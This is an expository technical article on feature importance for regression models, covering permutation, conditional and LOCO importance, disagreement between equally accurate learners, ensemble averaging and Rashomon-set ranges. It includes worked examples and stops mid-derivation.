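# Feature importance that depends on the regression learner, and why permutation importance fails away from the data

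## What feature importance scores are and what they could be about

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input of a prediction model matters for predicting an outcome. A hospital that predicts the length of a stay from age, diagnosis and forty laboratory values may want to know which of the forty it could stop measuring. A biologist with expression levels for a thousand genes wants to know which of them are associated with the response to a drug. The model is often too complicated to read, so analysts compute scores from its behavior. The many methods for doing this often disagree, partly because "matters" has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe feature importance as a family of questions with different answers and decline to pick one definition as correct.

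### Learners, fitted models and loss

Regression means predicting a numerical outcome $Y$ from features $X_1, \dots, X_p$. Training data are rows that contain both the features and the outcome. A *learner* is a procedure that turns training data into a prediction function, and a *fitted model* is the function $f$ that the learner returns for one dataset and one random seed. For example, random forest is a learner, and a particular forest trained on 500 house sales is a fitted model. The same learner would return a somewhat different function for another 500 sales.

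Four learners are common in research on importance scores. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the rows, and averages their predictions. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Kernel regression, in its simplest form, predicts at a point by averaging the outcomes of the training rows around it, giving nearer rows more weight.

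A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is. Regression usually uses squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$. The expected loss of a fitted model over the whole population is its *risk*. Loss on the training rows is a poor guide to risk, because a flexible learner can fit the noise in those rows. In a simulation in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020), a random forest had a low error on its training rows and a much higher one on fresh rows. Analysts therefore withhold some rows from training and measure loss on these *held-out data*.

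### Permutation importance, worked by hand

Permutation importance is the rise in a fitted model's loss when somebody shuffles one feature's column. The procedure is short:

1. Compute the mean loss of the fitted model on a dataset, preferably a held-out one.
2. Shuffle the column of feature $j$ and leave the outcome and all other columns as they are.
3. Compute the mean loss of the same fitted model on the altered rows, without retraining.
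4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average.

For a single shuffle, with $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for row $i$ after the shuffle of column $j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a fitted model predicts a flat's yearly heating cost, in hundreds of euros, as 4 × rooms + 2 × radiators. Here are five held-out flats, before and after one shuffle of the radiator column.

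| Flat | Rooms | Radiators | Cost | Prediction | Squared error | Radiators, shuffled | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 49 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 28 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 4/5 = 0.8 before the shuffle and 88/5 = 17.6 after it, so the importance score for radiators is 16.8. If we apply the same reordering to the room column instead, the flats have 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4 rooms. The squared errors are then 81, 121, 64, 49 and 25, with a mean of 68, so the score for rooms is 67.2.

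Scores vary from one shuffle to another, which is why step 4 uses several. An example in *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, uses 30 shuffles per feature on a medical dataset. The top feature scores 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050, measured in $R^2$, the share of outcome variance that the model explains. Scores also depend on the choice of loss. In the same example, the score for the patient's sex is clearly above the shuffling noise under $R^2$ and squared error, but not under absolute percentage error.

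Some definitions of permutation importance use a ratio of losses instead of a difference. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines *model reliance* as the loss after scrambling a feature divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. For the flats, the ratio is 22 for radiators and 85 for rooms.

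The procedure goes back to Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), where it needed no held-out set. Each tree in a forest trains on rows drawn with replacement from the training data, which leaves out about a third of the rows. These are the tree's *out-of-bag* rows. After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled one variable among its out-of-bag rows, ran those rows down the tree and saved the predicted classes. The trees' out-of-bag votes then gave a predicted class for every row, and the variable's score was the percentage rise in the misclassification rate. His examples were classification problems, but the same procedure works for regression forests with squared loss.

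One of Breiman's examples shows why importance scores need careful reading. On a diabetes dataset with eight variables, variable 2 had by far the highest importance score, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest that used variable 2 alone had a test error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for all eight. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical and informative, a forest splits on each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases the error, even though a forest that has one of them gains nothing from the other.

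### What shuffling does to the distribution of the features

Related features cause a second difficulty, which requires some terms from probability to describe. In a dataset with columns for birth year and high school graduation year, the *marginal distribution* of graduation year is how common each year is on its own, and the *joint distribution* is how common each pair of years is. The *conditional distribution* of graduation year given a birth year covers only the people born in that year, so for 1990 it is concentrated around 2008. The *support* of the joint distribution is the set of combinations that can occur.

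Suppose one person was born in 1950 and graduated in 1968, and another was born in 1990 and graduated in 2008. Swapping their graduation years leaves the marginal distribution of graduation year unchanged, but the second person now graduates 22 years before birth. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives a similar example of what happens when a method mixes values from different rows. Shuffling feature $j$ replaces the joint distribution $P(X_j, X_{-j})$, where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features, with the product $P(X_j)\,P(X_{-j})$. The two are equal only when feature $j$ is independent of the rest.

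An input outside the support is an *off-support point*. Researchers often use the term loosely, for combinations that could occur but are so rare that there is no training data near them. Mase and colleagues give the example of the youngest defendant in a criminal dataset paired with the largest number of prior arrests. They also note that no method reliably determines exactly where a support ends, so the loose usage is hard to avoid. Prediction at a point with no training data nearby is *extrapolation*. In a mild case from the heating example, shuffling the room column produced a flat with five rooms and one radiator, which had a squared error of 121, the largest among the five flats. Researchers disagree about whether such predictions belong in an importance score at all.

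### Conditional importance and LOCO importance

Two alternatives avoid the mismatched rows, at least in principle. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write them in a common notation. *Conditional importance* keeps the fitted model and replaces the feature with a draw $\tilde X_j$ from its distribution given the other features:

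$$\mathrm{CI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

The draw uses no information about $Y$ beyond what the other features contain. For example, a person born in 1990 would receive the graduation year of another person born in 1990. Permutation importance has the same formula, but with $\tilde X_j$ drawn from the marginal distribution $P(X_j)$.

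*Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance* drops the column, runs the learner again to get a second fitted model $f_{-j}$, and compares the two:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Suppose the learner, refitted without the radiator column, returns 6 × rooms. This model predicts 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 for the five flats. It is off by one on the same four flats as before, so the mean squared error is again 0.8. The LOCO importance of radiators, estimated on these flats, is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, while their permutation importance was 16.8. Both scores are correct, because the first model's predictions do depend on the radiator count, but a model fitted without it is just as accurate.

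Real data produce the same kind of disagreement. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days, and it explained 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of 2011 in the top six features, but in different orders.

### A question about the model and a question about the data

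Behind the disagreement lie two different things that a person might want to know. One is what this fitted model relies on for its accuracy. The other is how much information about the outcome a feature carries in the population, whatever model anyone happens to fit. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call the first extrinsic and the second intrinsic importance. The intrinsic kind has a definition in which no fitted model appears:

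$$\psi_j = R(f^*_{-j}) - R(f^*).$$

Here $R$ is risk, $f^*$ is the best possible predictor using all features, and $f^*_{-j}$ is the best possible predictor without feature $j$. Under squared loss, $f^*(x)$ is the average outcome among all cases with features $x$. The value of $\psi_j$ depends only on the data distribution and the loss, although estimating it usually means fitting models.

Either question can be the sensible one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws the contrast for Shapley values, which score a feature by its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed to the model. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, since that model makes the decision. A cancer biologist looking for genes that govern a drug response is not interested in the particular regression model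 used, which may be one of many that fit the data equally well.

The two answers can differ completely. In a small example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, and the fitted model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real rows the model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, and the expected squared loss is 1. Shuffling feature 1 breaks the match between the copies and raises the loss to 3. Feature 1 therefore gets a permutation importance of 2, even though it carries no information about the outcome.

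Permutation importance measures what a model relies on for its accuracy, which can differ from what moves its predictions. Molnar and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 20 features that had no connection to the outcome. The model overfitted, so its predictions changed with the features, but permutation importance on test data showed every feature to be irrelevant because none of them helped the model predict new cases. Somebody who wants to know what moves the predictions, whether or not they are accurate, needs a score that doesn't use the outcome.

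A feature's importance in the data can be defined in more than one way. A feature may be informative on its own but add nothing useful once the others are known, as when it nearly copies another feature. Intrinsic importance measures what a feature adds to the others, so it can be zero even for a feature that correlates strongly with the outcome. It also doesn't measure causal effect. Raskutti and colleagues treat the effect of intervening on a feature as a separate notion of relevance, which can differ from predictive value when, for example, a hidden common cause drives both the feature and the outcome.

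Permutation importance, by construction, describes the fitted model. Fisher and colleagues chose the word "reliance" over "importance" to make this plain, and scikit-learn's documentation warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one. Many users still want to learn about the underlying relationship. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, distinguish a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour, from using the same score to estimate something about that relationship. Their criticism of permutation concerns the second use.

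The label "model-agnostic" makes the two easy to confuse. It means that a method can run on any fitted model, because it needs only the model's predictions. The scores can still differ between models, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, directly after giving the formula. In the example of the five flats, the models 4 × rooms + 2 × radiators and 6 × rooms have the same mean squared error, 0.8. Under the same shuffles as before, switching from the first model to the second raises the score for rooms from 67.2 to 163.2 and lowers the score for radiators from 16.8 to zero.

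## Why equally accurate regressors rank features differently

The two models of heating costs had the same error and very different importance scores, but their coefficients were made up for the example. In practice, differences like this come from the choice of learner. Several research groups have measured them by training many learners on the same dataset and comparing the feature rankings.

### How much rankings change with the learner

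Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020) gave an early description of the problem in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*. They fitted four models to the Boston housing data, a practice dataset with 506 records and 13 features, and scored the features with SHAP. SHAP algorithms estimate each feature's Shapley value for a single prediction, and the feature's score for the whole model is the mean absolute value over many rows. The score doesn't use the outcome, so it reflects how much each feature moves the predictions.

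Linear regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.73 on validation data. A random forest, boosted trees and a support vector machine (a kernel method) all exceeded 0.85. Boosted trees are small trees fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The forest and the boosted trees both put the share of poorer residents first and the number of rooms second, though the forest gave rooms much more weight. The support vector machine reversed that order. Parr and colleagues argued that a feature's effect on prices exists in the data with or without a model, and that nobody could tell which of these rankings, if any, described it.

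Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, made a similar comparison with 21 models. Electrospinning uses a high voltage to pull a polymer solution into fine fibres, and engineers want to know which settings control the fibre diameter. The dataset has 96 experiments and four settings: solution concentration, voltage, flow rate, and distance from the tip to the collector. The models came from five families: linear, tree-based, kernel, neural network and nearest-neighbour (which predicts from the most similar training rows). For each model, the researchers ranked the settings by mean absolute SHAP value.

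| Setting | Mean rank | Standard deviation | Ranked first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.000 | 0.000 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 2.905 | 0.921 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 3.000 | 0.926 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance | 3.095 | 0.526 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

The last four columns are numbers of models, derived from the published means and standard deviations. Concentration ranked first in all 21 models, which makes physical sense because it sets the viscosity of the solution. The rankings of flow rate and voltage varied the most. An engineer with one model would have had roughly even odds of finding flow rate ranked second or last.

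Mahdian and colleagues measured the agreement between the models' feature rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and zero on average for unrelated ones. The mean over all pairs of models was 0.584, which they call moderate agreement. They also report an agreement of 1.000 on the top feature and 0.778 on the top three.

With only four features, a shared first place accounts for all of the agreement in these figures. If every model put concentration first and ordered the other three settings at random, the expected Spearman correlation would be 0.6. Two models' top threes would overlap by 7/9 on average, which matches the observed 0.778. Below first place, the models agreed on average about as much as random orderings would. The orderings were not random, since tree-based models agreed with each other more than linear models agreed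 with neural networks, but agreement within families and disagreement between them roughly cancelled out.

The study is limited here by its use of SHAP scores instead of permutation importance, its small dataset, and its default or minimally tuned models. It also used one algorithm to compute SHAP values for trees and another for all other models. The 21 models differed in accuracy. The tree ensembles approached an $R^2$ of 0.9 in cross-validation, linear models did moderately well, and the neural networks did worse and varied between folds. Some models from different families had comparable accuracy, but the agreement figures pool all 21, so part of the disagreement probably comes from models that fit badly.

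Learners can agree quite well when there is more data and a stronger signal. In *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022) predicted the prices of 4,463 round diamonds from nine features, using a random forest ($R^2$ of 0.94 on held-out diamonds) and a neural network (0.93). They computed five importance measures for each model, including permutation importance, and found broadly the same results for both.

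Three measures were exceptions. LOCO's statistical tests detected less with the network, which Blesch and colleagues attribute to the network's instability from one refit to the next. Scores also differed for SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among the features, and for a measure that shuffles a feature only within subgroups of similar rows. The researchers suspect the cause is the near-perfect correlation between a stone's length and width, which differ by less than 0.02 mm in this sample because it includes only round stones.

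Unlike these comparisons, a classification study by Balfaqih and Arief (2026), *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, separates the effect of the learner from the randomness of a single training run. They trained six models to predict whether a medical shipment would travel by air, using 5,964 shipments and 47 features. Mean accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. They retrained each model 20 times, each time with a new train-test split, and computed a SHAP ranking for each run. They then compared the rankings' top five features using Jaccard similarity (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either).

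Across retrainings of the same learner, the similarity was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for the baseline neural network. When each learner's scores were averaged over the 20 retrainings, the mean similarity between learners was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 1.00. Averaging had removed most of the random variation between retrainings, so the remaining differences between learners were mostly systematic. The linear model and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country and the product group, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value.

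Two models can have similar accuracy but be right about different cases. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used a stricter condition and compared only models that predicted the same classes. Over 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, 35.4% of pairs still had SHAP rankings with a Spearman correlation below 0.5, and models of different types disagreed much more than models of the same type. Models that meet this condition can still be different functions, because two classifiers can predict the same class with quite different probabilities. In regression, by contrast, two models that predict the same number everywhere in the data are the same function there.

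Sometimes a test can show which group of learners is misleading about the data. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained twelve families of classifiers to predict which of 199 tumour peptides provoke an immune response. The source gene received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total SHAP value in every model that gives each gene its own weight, but at most 3.7% in every tree-based model. When González shuffled the gene labels among the peptides, making them uninformative, the gene column received the same share as before. The dataset has 173 genes for 199 peptides, so a model with one weight per gene can almost memorise the training rows. The high scores may describe those models correctly, but they are wrong about the biology, and retraining without the gene confirmed that the models did not need it.

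### Three sources of error in a fitted model

A fitted model is an imperfect copy of the best possible predictor $f^*$, and different learners produce different imperfections. The *excess risk* of a fitted model $f$ measures their total size: $\mathcal{E}(f) = R(f) - R(f^*)$, the gap between its expected loss and that of the best possible predictor. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, use a decomposition from earlier work by Bottou and Bousquet to divide this gap into three parts:

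$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_{D}) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(f) - R(f_{D})}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Here $f_{\mathcal F}$ is the best function the learner can represent, $f_D$ is the representable function that best fits the training data, and $f$ is the function that training returned.

*Approximation error* is the error that remains even with unlimited data. Suppose $y = x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of the best straight line is $\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. The numerator equals $\mathbb{E}[x^3]$, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. Linear regression therefore predicts the mean of $y$, 1/3, everywhere. Shuffling $x$ or refitting without it doesn't change the predictions, so permutation importance and LOCO importance are both zero.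 The intrinsic importance of $x$ is the whole variance of the outcome, $1/5 - 1/9 = 4/45$ (about 0.089). A forest or a neural network with enough data would learn the relationship between $x$ and $y$ and give $x$ a positive importance.

Blesch and colleagues saw the same failure in simulations with twelve features, six of which affected the outcome. When they used linear or logistic regression as the learner, the relevant features with a nonlinear effect ranked in the top six about as often as irrelevant features. None of the importance measures they tried corrected this.

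Interactions between features cause approximation error too. A linear model's SHAP value for a feature is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, whatever values the other features take. Thackshanaramana uses this to argue that if the true function contains an interaction, linear and tree-based models will still disagree as the dataset grows.

*Estimation error* comes from training on a limited sample. Suppose floor area and the number of rooms predict house prices about equally well. A tree's first split uses whichever of the two separates the prices better in the training data, and a new sample of 500 sales can change that choice. All the later splits depend on the first. A forest averages over many trees, so the effect is milder, but a new sample still changes its scores. The similarity of 0.76 between retrained forests in the freight study roughly indicates the size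 of this effect, although a new random seed also contributed to the difference.

*Optimisation error* comes from the training procedure itself. A neural network starts from random weights, and different starting weights usually lead to different functions, even on identical data. Forests have some of this randomness too, because each split considers only a random subset of the features. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that similarly accurate neural networks for predicting credit risk agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a decision. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 23% of feature pairs had no stable order across 50 models trained on the same rows with different seeds. The figure rose to 37% when the train-test split changed along with the seed.

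An operating system update can be enough to change which model a tuning procedure selects. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes a procedure that chose a neural network with two layers of 21 units. Under a newer version of the operating system, with the same hardware and Python packages, it chose five layers of 80 units, and the typical error on held-out experiments fell from 5.8 to 5.07. The update did not affect the procedures for the forest, the boosted trees or the linear models.

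Two learners can have the same excess risk for different reasons. A linear model may miss a feature's curved effect that a network captures, while the network loses the same amount of accuracy to noise in its weights. Their $R^2$ values are then similar, but the linear model underestimates that feature's importance in every run, while the network's errors fall on different features from run to run. Permutation importance adds another source of disagreement because learners also make different predictions for the unrealistic rows that shuffling creates.

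### How the errors enter a LOCO score

For LOCO importance, Paillard and colleagues worked out exactly how the excess risk enters the score. The test loss $R_n$ of the full model $f$, and likewise of the reduced model $f_{-j}$, consists of the lowest possible risk, the model's own excess risk, and noise from having a limited number of test rows:

$$R_n(f) = R(f^*) + \mathcal{E}(f) + \text{noise}, \qquad R_n(f_{-j}) = R(f^*_{-j}) + \mathcal{E}(f_{-j}) + \text{noise}.$$

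The excess risk of the reduced model is its gap from the best predictor that also lacks feature $j$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LOCO}}_j = \underbrace{R(f^*_{-j}) - R(f^*)}_{\psi_j} + \mathcal{E}(f_{-j}) - \mathcal{E}(f) + \text{noise}.$$

The first difference is the intrinsic importance $\psi_j$, so the score's error is the reduced model's excess risk minus the full model's, plus sampling noise. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test rows. The proof assumes that the best predictor's loss has a finite variance and that the fitted model's loss approaches the best predictor's as the data grow. The second assumption fails when a straight line is fitted to a parabola.

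A table with invented numbers shows how two equally accurate learners can rank features in opposite orders. In this example, the outcome is heating cost, and the features include insulation and floor area.

| | Risk, all features | Risk without insulation | Risk without floor area | LOCO, insulation | LOCO, floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
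| Forest | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Network | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Both learners have an excess risk of 0.20 with all features. Without insulation, the forest's excess risk is 1.45 − 1.30 = 0.15, so its score for insulation is too low by 0.05. Without floor area, its excess risk is 0.30, so its score for floor area is too high by 0.10. The network's errors are the other way around, with insulation scored too high and floor area too low. The network ranks the two features correctly and the forest doesn't, but the first column doesn't show this.

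An accuracy check on the full model thus covers only one of the two models that determine the score. A learner can even predict perfectly and still give a wrong score. In the parabola example, where $y = x^2$, suppose the dataset also has a column $z$ that equals $x^2$. Linear regression on both columns copies $z$ and makes no errors. Without $z$, it fits a flat line with a risk of 4/45, so the LOCO importance of $z$ is 0.089. A flexible learner without $z$ can compute it from $x$, so it gives $z$ a score of zero. This is the intrinsic importance, since $z$ adds nothing to what $x$ already contains. The error in the linear model's score is the reduced model's excess risk of 4/45 minus the full model's excess risk of zero.

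The errors can also cancel: if the full and reduced models fall short of their best possible versions by the same amount, the LOCO score is correct even if both models are poor. The score can also be negative, because dropping a useless column often makes learning a little easier, which can give the reduced model the lower excess risk.

How much this matters depends on how fast the excess risk shrinks as data accumulate. Williamson and colleagues (2023) assumed that it shrinks faster than the sampling noise, which would make it negligible in large datasets. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible learners meet this condition. For neural networks with $d$ features, they cite typical convergence rates slower than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Even at that rate, halving the distance to $f^*$ with 20 features would take $2^{22}$ (about four million) times as many rows. This calculation is pessimistic because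 real data often have a simpler underlying structure that makes learning faster, but Paillard and colleagues still doubt that such learners converge quickly enough.

### Averaging models or averaging scores

An obvious response to unstable scores is to fit many models and average either their scores or their predictions. Averaging the predictions produces a single combined model, called an *ensemble*, which has its own score.

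Averaged scores estimate what a learner would give on average over new training runs. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) separates this average from the score of one fitted model and divides the total error into the learner's bias, its variance and the noise of a finite test sample. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, computes the average by refitting the learner on many resamples of the data. Refitting shows how much the score varies, and averaging reduces that variation but not the bias. Some researchers also average scores over a Rashomon set, which contains all models of some class whose loss is close to that of a reference model.

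For LOCO, Paillard and colleagues show that scoring the ensemble is usually better than averaging its members' scores. Suppose the best possible prediction for a house is 12, and two models predict 10 and 14. Each has a squared error of 4 relative to the best prediction, but their average prediction is 12, which has an error of zero. More generally, under squared loss, an ensemble has lower excess risk than its members do on average whenever the members differ. Scoring the ensemble therefore removes part of the members' excess risk before LOCO's subtraction, which averaging their LOCO scores does not do.

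Paillard and colleagues also estimate how much this helps. For $B$ models whose predictions have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they find that

$$\text{error of the ensemble's score} = \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big) \times \text{error of the averaged scores} + \text{noise}.$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the error falls by almost half. Adding more models can't bring the factor below 0.5. The error falls further when the models differ more from each other, which is a reason to train each one on its own random resample of the rows (*bagging*) as well as with its own seed.

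The case for ensembles depends on experiments as well as theory, because the theory has two gaps. First, the formula assumes that the full and reduced models have the same squared bias, which then cancels in the subtraction. This assumption fails when approximation error is the problem. An average of straight lines is a straight line, so an ensemble of linear regressions still gives the parabola's $x$ a score of zero. Second, averaging lowers both excess risks but doesn't always bring them closer together. If both are 0.20 for single models, the LOCO error is zero. If an ensemble lowers the full model's excess risk to 0.05 and the reduced model's only to 0.10, the error grows to 0.05.

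Conditional importance behaves differently, because it uses the same fitted model twice. Write the fitted model as $f = f^* + \delta$, where $\delta(x)$ is its error at the point $x$, and suppose the outcome is $f^*(X)$ plus independent noise. Let $\tilde X$ be a row in which feature $j$ has been replaced by a draw from its conditional distribution. Under squared loss, the model's error adds $\mathbb{E}[\delta(X)^2]$ to the loss on the real rows and $\mathbb{E}[\delta(\tilde X)^2]$ to the loss on the altered rows. The altered rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones, so these two terms are equal and drop out of the difference. What remains is

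$$\mathrm{CI}_j(f) = \mathrm{CI}_j(f^*) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X) - f^*(\tilde X))\,\delta(\tilde X)\big].$$

The model's error now appears only to the first power. An ensemble's error is the average of its members' errors, so its score is the average of their scores, apart from sampling noise.

This doesn't make conditional importance more accurate than LOCO. A straight line fitted to the parabola still gives $x$ a conditional importance of zero, and the remaining term in the formula then exactly cancels the true value. In practice, the conditional distribution must also be estimated from the data, which adds an error that averaging prediction models can't remove.

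Permutation importance also applies one fitted model to two sets of rows. Paillard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for it, but they also assume that the probability density is not close to zero for any combination of feature values. Without that assumption, a model that is accurate on real rows may be far off on shuffled ones. The two squared terms are guaranteed to cancel exactly only if the shuffled feature is independent of the others.

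### Experiments with ensembles

Paillard and colleagues tested both strategies on Friedman 1, a standard simulated dataset with the formula

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_0 X_1) + 20(X_2 - 0.5)^2 + 10X_3 + 5X_4 + \text{noise}.$$

The data had 20 independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and 15 of them were irrelevant. The noise had the same variance as the signal. Two of the relevant features, $X_2$ and $X_4$, have nearly equal intrinsic importance (2.22 and 2.08), so a small estimation error can reverse their order. Linear regression would give $X_2$ a score near zero and rank it below $X_4$ every time, because the effect of $X_2$ is a parabola symmetric about the middle of its range.

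The learners were random forests and neural networks with more than 3,500 weights, and the results cover 100 random seeds. The researchers treated the importance values from a sample of 100,000 rows as the truth. For both learners, LOCO and SAGE scores from an ensemble had a lower mean squared error than averaged scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. For the neural network, averaging the scores could reduce their variance more than the ensemble did, but it left a large bias that outweighed the gain.

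The ensemble's advantage was larger with bagging than when only the seed changed. When only the seed changed, neural networks gained more than forests, as expected if a network depends more on its random starting weights than a tree does on its random choice of features. For conditional importance, the difference between the strategies was negligible. On Friedman 1 and two other simulated datasets with 512 rows each, the ensemble predicted much better than its members, but its permutation importance scores were barely more accurate.

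Both learners can fit these simulated functions almost perfectly given enough noise-free data. Paillard and colleagues chose this setup to keep approximation error out of the comparison. The results therefore show that ensembles reduce the two kinds of error that vary from run to run, but not that averaging can reconcile a learner that can represent the true function with one that can't.

The largest test used data from the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, to predict the body mass index of 46,382 people from protein levels in their blood. The researchers started with 2,922 proteins and kept the 50 with the strongest linear association with body mass index. They trained ten boosted-tree models, each with its own settings and resample of the rows. The ensemble reached an $R^2$ of 0.62 in cross-validation, while the single models averaged 0.54.

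Both strategies gave high LOCO scores to well-known markers of obesity such as leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce to regulate appetite. The ensemble also gave clearly positive scores to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and that earlier research links to fat mass and insulin. With averaged scores, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero, so an analyst might have dropped them. Both strategies use the same fitted models, ten with all 50 proteins and ten more for each protein left out, so the ensemble requires no extra training.

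Nobody knows the true importance of these proteins, so the evidence for the ensemble's ranking is its biological plausibility. The gap between 0.54 and 0.62 may also overstate how much averaging helps well-tuned models, since the settings varied widely, with learning rates between 0.01 and 1. The initial screening could also have discarded a protein whose link to body mass index looked like the parabola, with high values at both extremes, because its linear association would have been almost zero. Such a protein would never have reached any of the ten models.

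Paillard and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they knew which genes were informative. From the gene expression data of 572 breast cancer patients, they kept ten genes that earlier research had identified as drivers of the cancer's subtype. They shuffled another 40 genes across patients so that these carried no information. With ensembles of ten models, LOCO found the ten driver genes sooner when they scored the ensemble as a whole than when they averaged the individual models' scores. This held for both neural networks and logistic regression.

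## How far importance can range across a set of good models

When equally accurate models disagree about a feature's importance, one option is to score an ensemble, which gives one number per feature. Another is to report the lowest and highest importance the feature can have among models that predict well. Fisher and colleagues developed this approach, partly because they doubt that ensembles resolve the disagreement, since many different ensembles may also fit the data equally well.

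### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

An analyst first fixes a model class $\mathcal F$, such as all linear functions of the features. The analyst then picks a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ as a benchmark for accuracy, and a margin $\varepsilon$. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose risk exceeds the benchmark's by at most the margin:

$$\mathcal S(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal F : R(f) \le R(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \}.$$

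The name "Rashomon set" comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. The reference model can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for predicting injury severity, or a model fitted to a separate part of the data.

*Model class reliance* is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance on a feature within this set. Fisher and colleagues measure reliance as a ratio of losses, but a difference also works. If the upper end is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little increase in error. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. The range doesn't depend on the training procedure or the random seed, because it covers every model in the set, however that model was trained.

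### A worked range for two correlated features

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$. Consider the models $(1-w)x_1 + w x_2$, where $w$ moves weight from the first feature to the second. The true function has $w = 0$, and the other models' predictions differ from it by $w(x_2 - x_1)$. Since $x_2 - x_1$ has variance $2(1-0.9) = 0.2$, the excess risk is $0.2w^2$. With the true function as the reference and a margin of 0.02, the Rashomon set contains every model with $w$ from −0.316 to 0.316. If the noise has variance 0.2, the models at the two ends of this range have an $R^2$ of 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the true function.

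For linear models under squared loss, permutation importance has a simple formula, which Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give in this form:

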